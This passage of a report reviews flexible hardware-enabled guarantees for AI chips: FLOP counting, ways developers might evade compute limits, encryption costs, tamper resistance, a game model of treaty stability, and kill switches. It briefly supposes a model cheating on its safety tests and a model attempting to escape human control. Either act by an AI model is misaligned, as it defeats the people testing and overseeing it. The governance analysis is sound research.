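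That may be good enough for domestic regulation, but Petrie and Aarne see software mainly as a temporary measure for rival states to use while engineers develop hardware that both sides can trust.

### Adding up the computation in a training run

The best-developed example of a flexHEG check is counting the FLOP used to train a model. Each guarantee processor signs a receipt for its chip's contribution. Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts and remove details the regulator doesn't need.

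Suppose devices A, B and C train a model under a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A performs 4 × 10^24 FLOP, B 3 × 10^24 and C 2 × 10^24. These amounts are far too large for single chips, and a real run would use thousands. A guarantee processor checks the three receipts, adds them to get 9 × 10^24, and signs the claim "this model took under 10^25 FLOP". The developer gives the regulator only that claim, so the exact total and the division of work stay private.

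Simple addition overcounts computation when devices pass results back and forth, as they constantly do in training. Suppose device A sends its results to device B, which does its own work and sends the combined results back. A then passes them to device C. If each device kept only one running total, A would add B's total, which already includes A's original work, to its own and count that work twice. The table shows the difference, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

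| Event | Single running total | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A does 4 units | 4 | A 4 |
| B receives A's results and does 3 | 7 | A 4, B 3 |
| A receives B's results | 4 + 7 = 11 | A 4, B 3 |
| C receives A's results and does 2 | 13 | A 4, B 3, C 2 |

The single total reaches 13 and appears to break the limit of 10, although the devices did only 9 units of work. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each source:

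1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear any earlier results from its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets its count to zero.
3. It attaches its whole log to any data it sends to another device.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total is the sum of the entries. A log covering a million sources would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

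This method also makes false declarations harder. A developer might say that 80% of a data center is serving users and 20% is training a model, when all of it is training one model. The logs would show that the supposedly separate chips had contributed to the same result.

A subtler trick is to finish one run, save the results, and feed them into another run disguised as training data. To prevent this, the interlock would record a hash, a short fingerprint, of data arriving from outside. An auditor could later confirm that they had inspected data with that hash and found that humans had made it. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some minimum time. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, though the nine waits between ten runs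 add up to 27 months.

The scheme assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's operations accurately. The interlock could use the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or the chip's power consumption. Counters are convenient, but using them requires trusting the AI chip, which the interlock was partly meant to avoid. Power consumption is harder to falsify but gives only an approximate count.

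A developer with a receipt for one model could also have secretly trained a larger one. To rule this out, the developer would have to account for the full capacity of all its chips, including idle time. Part I calls this "compute accounting", and it works only if the regulator knows about all the chips.

Checking other claims, such as whether a run used reinforcement learning, would require much more information. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to record every mathematical operation and data transfer as it happens, then check samples. They estimate that each chip would produce about 10 KB of records per second. A million chips would produce 10 GB per second, too much for one device to store, so the devices would have to share the analysis. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable research goal, but it's much less developed than FLOP counting.

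### What it would cost in computing power and time

Encryption takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate its cost on an H100 by assuming 75 operations per byte and a chip capable of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's compute |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between nearby GPUs | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
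| The chip's high-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The paper's formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, but using 128 GB/s gives the stated result. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption hardware could reduce the burden. The network card is appealing partly because it handles much less traffic than the chip's memory. The authors think a cost increase of roughly 1–2% would be acceptable in typical conditions, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support.

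Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned enormous data centers for 2025–2030, which might still be in use when much more powerful AI arrives. For integrated hardware, they allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, and older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start active work, so this route was never likely to cover most frontier computing by 2027.

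### Heat, repairs and determined attackers

The enclosure must let out the AI chip's heat, up to 1,200 watts in Nvidia's B200, without letting tools in. The interim report estimated that a copper wall 2 cm thick would keep a 700-watt chip at about 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C. That suggests an enclosed chip can be cooled, but with little margin for much hotter chips. Other designs use metal foam that air can pass through, or move heat between separate liquid loops at the enclosure wall.

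Repairs are awkward because they require opening the enclosure, which is also what an attacker would do. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. A sealed rack could include spare chips, but a larger enclosure has more parts that can fail and gives an attacker more chips per successful break-in.

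The authors became more pessimistic about attacks by states. In August 2024, they thought it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state likely could, though they couldn't estimate the cost per device. A state that helped design or manufacture the devices might also plant a subtle weakness in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges" among the disadvantages of on-chip verification. Rohlf's test is how much it costs to break each additional chip, and flexHEGs have not yet been shown to pass it.

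Better engineering wouldn't enable a guarantee processor to detect a user's intent. A model searching for security holes may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them. The processor can check the calculations, but not what the user does with the results.

Developers could also build a powerful system out of smaller models that each stay under the limit. In a mixture-of-experts system, for example, several networks handle different kinds of input. If a developer trains them separately, a guarantee processor can't easily detect that they belong together. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller expert networks to perform worse, which would limit the benefit of cheating, but they don't test this intuition. They suggest lowering the limits to account for this kind of cheating, or requiring developers to report their training runs so that regulators can look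 for suspiciously similar ones.

### Progress by late 2026

The 2024 memo set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, though the device wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that monitored a chip's power use. Such a device can help identify what kind of work a chip is doing, but it isn't an interlock.

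Other groups are working on individual parts. According to a job advertisement from Jonathan H., TamperSec, a company developing secure enclosures for AI hardware, was recruiting engineers to design tamper-detection layers. Wang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called ccAI that securely processes PCIe traffic for AI chips. It addresses a similar problem to the interlock, though it isn't a flexHEG project.

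Funding has come mainly from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round for flexHEG research in 2024 on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. In an undated call, Longview Philanthropy offered $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms more generally. Petrie and Aarne had proposed a $10–100 million program. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results.

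Commercial products are further along but do less. Supermicro's *Solution Brief Scontain Confidential AI* (2026) describes a server for confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a standard for restricting model weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

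Cryptography offers an alternative that doesn't depend on a sealed device. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company prove that a particular model produced an answer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70–95x. That is far too high for routine use on large workloads, and FlashProve covers a finished model's answers, not training. Hardware checks should add much less overhead, though the encryption estimates don't include the overhead of the checks themselves.

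The 2027 goal no longer looks realistic for a complete flexHEG. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought deployment might take two to four years if integration proved straightforward, so a fully funded program starting that month would have finished between spring 2027 and spring 2029. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated flexHEG-based claims as "requires R&D". If manufacturers began work now, integrated hardware would displace older chips at the frontier between about mid-2030 and late 2034.

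Simpler versions could still be ready in 2027, using attestation software, tamper-evident seals and security cameras. Most of the data centers from the current construction boom will probably open without anything stronger, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none. The retrofit therefore matters more than it did in 2025, since it may be the only way to bring those chips into a system that rival states would trust.

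## Using chip checks in international agreements, and the risk of abuse

Two rival states might both want limits on dangerous AI but fail to agree on any, because neither would accept limits without evidence that the other was complying. Gathering that evidence usually means letting someone look at secret work. Petrie and colleagues think the ideal solution would be an inspector whom both sides trusted and who reported only whether each was complying. They doubt that the major powers would trust any person or institution to do this, so they propose using flexHEGs, whose design both sides could audit.

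Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe what such agreements might look like. The obvious use of chip checks is to limit training runs, but they could also make warnings believable. If a model tried to cheat on its safety tests, its developer's government could prove this to rivals who might otherwise suspect a trick to slow them down.

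A state that is ahead in AI might also have to reassure others that it won't use its lead against them. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, states prevent anyone from getting far ahead by capping training compute, sharing their best models or giving each bloc a veto over new training runs. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state keeps advancing its AI but gives up technologies that would threaten others, such as missile defenses strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, but a lagging state has good reason to refuse it, because it might be too weak to bargain by the time some unforeseen weapon appeared.

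### Reporting versus enforcement

In a verification-based agreement, states put flexHEGs on a large share of their data center chips and use them to show that they are following the rules. The hardware does not prevent violations. If a state breaks the rules or stops reporting, the others retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits as well.

In a ruleset-based agreement, flexHEGs block forbidden work, such as training above a compute threshold unless the model passes certain safety checks. No state can rewrite the rules alone, so none can leave suddenly. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without flexHEGs, but the others would have time to react. The rules would also still apply to smuggled chips.

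Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than enforcement. Rules are hard to write in a form that a chip can check, and they can fail for one side only. A state that secretly found a flaw freeing all its chips at once could race ahead while its rivals' chips still obeyed the rules. It could also block any change to the rules by withholding its signature. Under verification, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed. But if the agreement collapsed, everyone would have unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

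Binding commitments are a compromise in which an owner puts rules on its own chips for a fixed period and can't remove them early. Others can verify this through the chips. Two states could make matching commitments without accepting an outside rulemaker. Each would renew well before the old commitment expired, so a missed renewal would be a warning. If neither wanted to go first, they could take turns binding a fraction of their chips at a time.

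### Who controls the rules

For rulesets, Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic procedure:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules.
2. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a valid one.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

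Requiring unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules are. The extension prevents any one approver from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

If one signature were enough to extend a set of rules, an approver could publicly sign stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in a hidden data center. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could refuse to sign until the third gave them what they wanted. A possible fix is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG that numbers every signature and won't sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

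A chip with expired rules could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. They compare this ruleset to a bill of rights. It would always allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside, and perhaps running particular models that authorities had approved as safe. No later rule could take these uses away, so nobody could reliably close a loophole or withdraw approval from a model that turned out to be dangerous.

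Dalrymple originally wanted a stronger safeguard, with built-in limits on future rules so that no update could ever make chips report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early flexHEGs probably couldn't offer this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in a formal language, then write a permanent layer of firmware to enforce the definitions. They would have to get it right the first time because nobody could patch it. Even then, the states in charge of the rules might not choose to limit their own power. Petrie and colleagues also worried that states would see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. They think the closest practical substitute is a chip that only verifies, perhaps with binding commitments, and has no forced updates. This keeps much of the privacy Dalrymple wanted but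 gives up most of the automatic enforcement.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to test whether states would keep such an agreement. Each of two rivals can comply or secretly cheat. Once one side detects the other's cheating, it abandons the limits too, and a race begins. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe is also worth 0.

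Let d be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first side to defect wins if it doesn't. Cooperation is stable when defecting is worth less than complying:

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With the example values W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, this becomes 1.35p < 1, so p must be below about 74%. The summary in Part I rounds this up to 75%, where defection is already very slightly advantageous (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125).

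The same summary and the main text of Part III also contain a more serious error. Both describe the agreement as stable if winning is worth *at least* 1.5 times the status quo. That should be *at most* 1.5 times, as in the appendix, because cheating becomes more tempting as the value of winning rises. The table applies the formula to a few other values and gives the highest chance of winning at which a potential defector would still do better to comply.

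| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If detection is very fast, a defector gains almost no head start, so p stays near 50% for evenly matched rivals and can't realistically go much lower. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, even instant detection wouldn't make the agreement stable once the value of winning, W, exceeds about 2.2 times the status quo. This is a real weakness because Aarne and Petrie estimate that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. Their figure of 1.5 is a compromise between that state and one that mostly wants to keep what it has.

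The 10% risk is easier to defend. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because they are considering a world without coordination, and because the respondents probably left out disasters such as a war between great powers. But the model depends on what the two governments believe the risk is, and the governments may be less worried than the researchers.

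The appendix also misstates the level of risk above which defection is never worthwhile. It gives 1/W, but the formula implies 1 − 1/W. The two are equal when W = 2, but when W = 3 the printed cutoff is 33% and the correct one is 67%, so a reader who relied on the printed cutoff could mistake an unstable agreement for a stable one.

Persuading the leader to join may be harder than keeping it in. A state with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

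They also list the model's simplifications. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it is. If a state valued defeat at 0.3, for example, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%. In the model, any detected violation ends the agreement, although real violations range from refusing an inspection to running a secret data center. The model also assumes that an agreement removes the major risks completely. Aarne and Petrie expect their conclusions to hold in a more realistic model. The general lessons probably would, since fast detection and fear of catastrophe should both help keep an agreement stable. But the claim that an agreement would be stable depends heavily on the choice of 1.5.

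### Building a device both sides trust

Fast detection is only useful if each government believes what the other's chips report. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, and a weakness in a physical enclosure could be even harder to find. They suggest that rivals design the enclosure together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. They think this kind of duplication would be tolerable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

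The factories would need watching too. Each bloc would have staff on site, and the organizers would assign chips at random to testing labs and customers. Experts would then examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If someone has slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This gives a 63% chance of detection for 1,000 devices but only 1% for ten. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against someone building a large secret cluster, but a poor one against theft of a powerful model, which Aarne and Petrie think may take only one compromised device.

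### From commercial security to treaties

Because no government is likely to build all this for a treaty that doesn't exist yet, Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that starts with security features companies already want. AI developers want to protect their models from theft, and cloud customers want to keep their data private. Confidential computing helps with both and already includes attestation. Governments could then require stronger versions in sensitive data centers. Later, an alarming event, such as a model making a serious attempt to escape human control, might persuade the major powers to extend the checks to all frontier developers. An international body would review the existing design, take sample chips apart, and start work on a better design.

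The early part of this path relied on the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. From 2026, the rule would have required extensive security measures in certain foreign data centers running export-controlled models, and the authors hoped governments would build on those requirements. A month after the authors published, the US government decided to rescind the rule. This removed the main legal pressure to follow the path, though the commercial demand remained.

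Aarne relied on that demand in a short talk at the end of May 2025. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argues that operators should be able to prove to outsiders how a data center is set up and what it is running. He wants to extend the existing patchwork of tools to the whole building and add tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access. An AI company could then show regulators that it was meeting its security requirements from moment to moment. Eventually, it might prove to a foreign government that a model had particular safeguards, or that humans could read the model's chain of thought.

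Aarne asked for both research and standards. Governments can't require verifiability or agree on it until someone has specified exactly what it means. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes another starting point, which is to use export enforcement to test mechanisms that later agreements might need. That could work even if no treaty is expected soon, though a check good enough to catch smugglers may be far too weak against a rival state.

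### Checks outside the AI chip

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a much broader study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, including Aarne, is less optimistic about adding new mechanisms to chips, because new chips take years to become a meaningful share of the total. Nobody can check the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and supervising its production would expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Hardware elsewhere in the data center, such as in the network, might take only months of focused effort to design and install. Factories could often make it with older processes that both sides can examine.

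Their main proposal works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors confirm what equipment a data center contains, and sensors then watch for changes.
2. As the data center operates, its confidential computing features or special network hardware produce cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it.
3. The state under inspection later sends the encrypted data and code to a neutral data center, which both sides monitor.
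4. Programs there confirm that the data matches the commitments, check it against the rules, and release only the result.

Human inspectors are essential to the first step, but they couldn't do all the checking because there are already millions of AI chips. Satellites and spies can help find undeclared data centers, but they can't reliably show what a known one is computing, and a government may hesitate to reveal what its spies have learned. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about data center computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much more doubtful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. Aarne and Petrie discuss drones that could prove they are set up only for defense, but call this one of their most speculative ideas.

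These criticisms apply mostly to flexHEGs built into the AI chip. The network card retrofit is already close to what Harack and colleagues recommend. Later research has moved further from the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world. The hardware that treaties need most is still immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places on-chip compute metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches at the research and development stage.

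### Kill switches and control over computing

A chip that needs a renewable operating license has a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues describe licensing as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. If the US government controlled the license, Chinese authorities would have a stronger reason to distrust Nvidia's chips.

One way to limit abuse is to let any of several major states issue the license a chip needs to run, so that the chip stops only if all of them refuse. This would protect buyers from a hostile government, but it would also weaken enforcement, because one friendly government could keep a violator's chips running.

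Aarne and Petrie argue that verification-only chips would add little to a government's power because the owner always knows what the chip is proving and can decline to prove it. That option protects owners less where the government punishes people who decline, and Part I acknowledges that governments could compel reports. Still, these chips can't block anything, which clearly makes them less dangerous than chips that can.

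Enforcement needs stronger safeguards, since whoever sets the rules can easily control what everyone does with the chips. Aarne and Petrie would restrict it to specialized AI chips, keep it out of personal devices, and require several states to approve each rule. This approval requirement protects the states from one another, but does much less to protect a citizen or company if those states all want the same abusive rule. The baseline ruleset would help in that case, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to include in early versions.

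Finally, they reply that governments will impose some oversight anyway if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that flexHEGs could make this oversight more private and less one-sided. This is plausible, but their plan includes a register of chips, random inspections and possibly cameras, so the gain in privacy depends on governments relaxing those measures as they gain confidence in the hardware.

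In *Trusted Chips*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, former visiting fellow Andreas Schumacher argues that talk of "trusted" chips combines export control, cybersecurity, trade policy and supply risks, which need separate solutions. On-chip security isn't technically feasible for much of the 70–80% of the semiconductor market made up of parts such as sensors and power chips. Aarne's proposals largely avoid this problem because they concern only AI chips, which have the necessary computing power. But Schumacher also wants policymakers to decide which chips they mean, what they are trying to prevent and how much certainty is enough. Aarne and Petrie leave most of those decisions to future negotiators.

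### Chips outside the system

When an agreement took effect, huge numbers of ordinary AI chips would already be in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, retrofits. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, since it would be easy to notice a state or large company buying enough of them to matter.

A government could also move some chips to a secret data center and claim to have lost them. Verification alone can't solve this problem, which is one reason Aarne and Petrie consider adding operating licenses to a verification-based agreement. The issuers could then prove that they had stopped renewing the missing chips' licenses.

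The number of sites inspectors must cover depends partly on whether developers can spread training across many places. Aarne and Petrie think that training leading models on large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, so they concentrate on data centers. Harack and colleagues are deliberately more pessimistic and assume that developers can split training among many data centers with little loss of efficiency. In that case, small data centers would need checks too, and exemptions would be riskier.

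Better algorithms are a problem even if the register is complete, because they let developers do more with the chips outside it. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help those with the most computing power, who should stay ahead and can use their lead to build defenses. They therefore aim to govern only the most advanced models at any given time. Older capabilities would keep spreading, and governments would have to rely on those defenses and on police and intelligence work.
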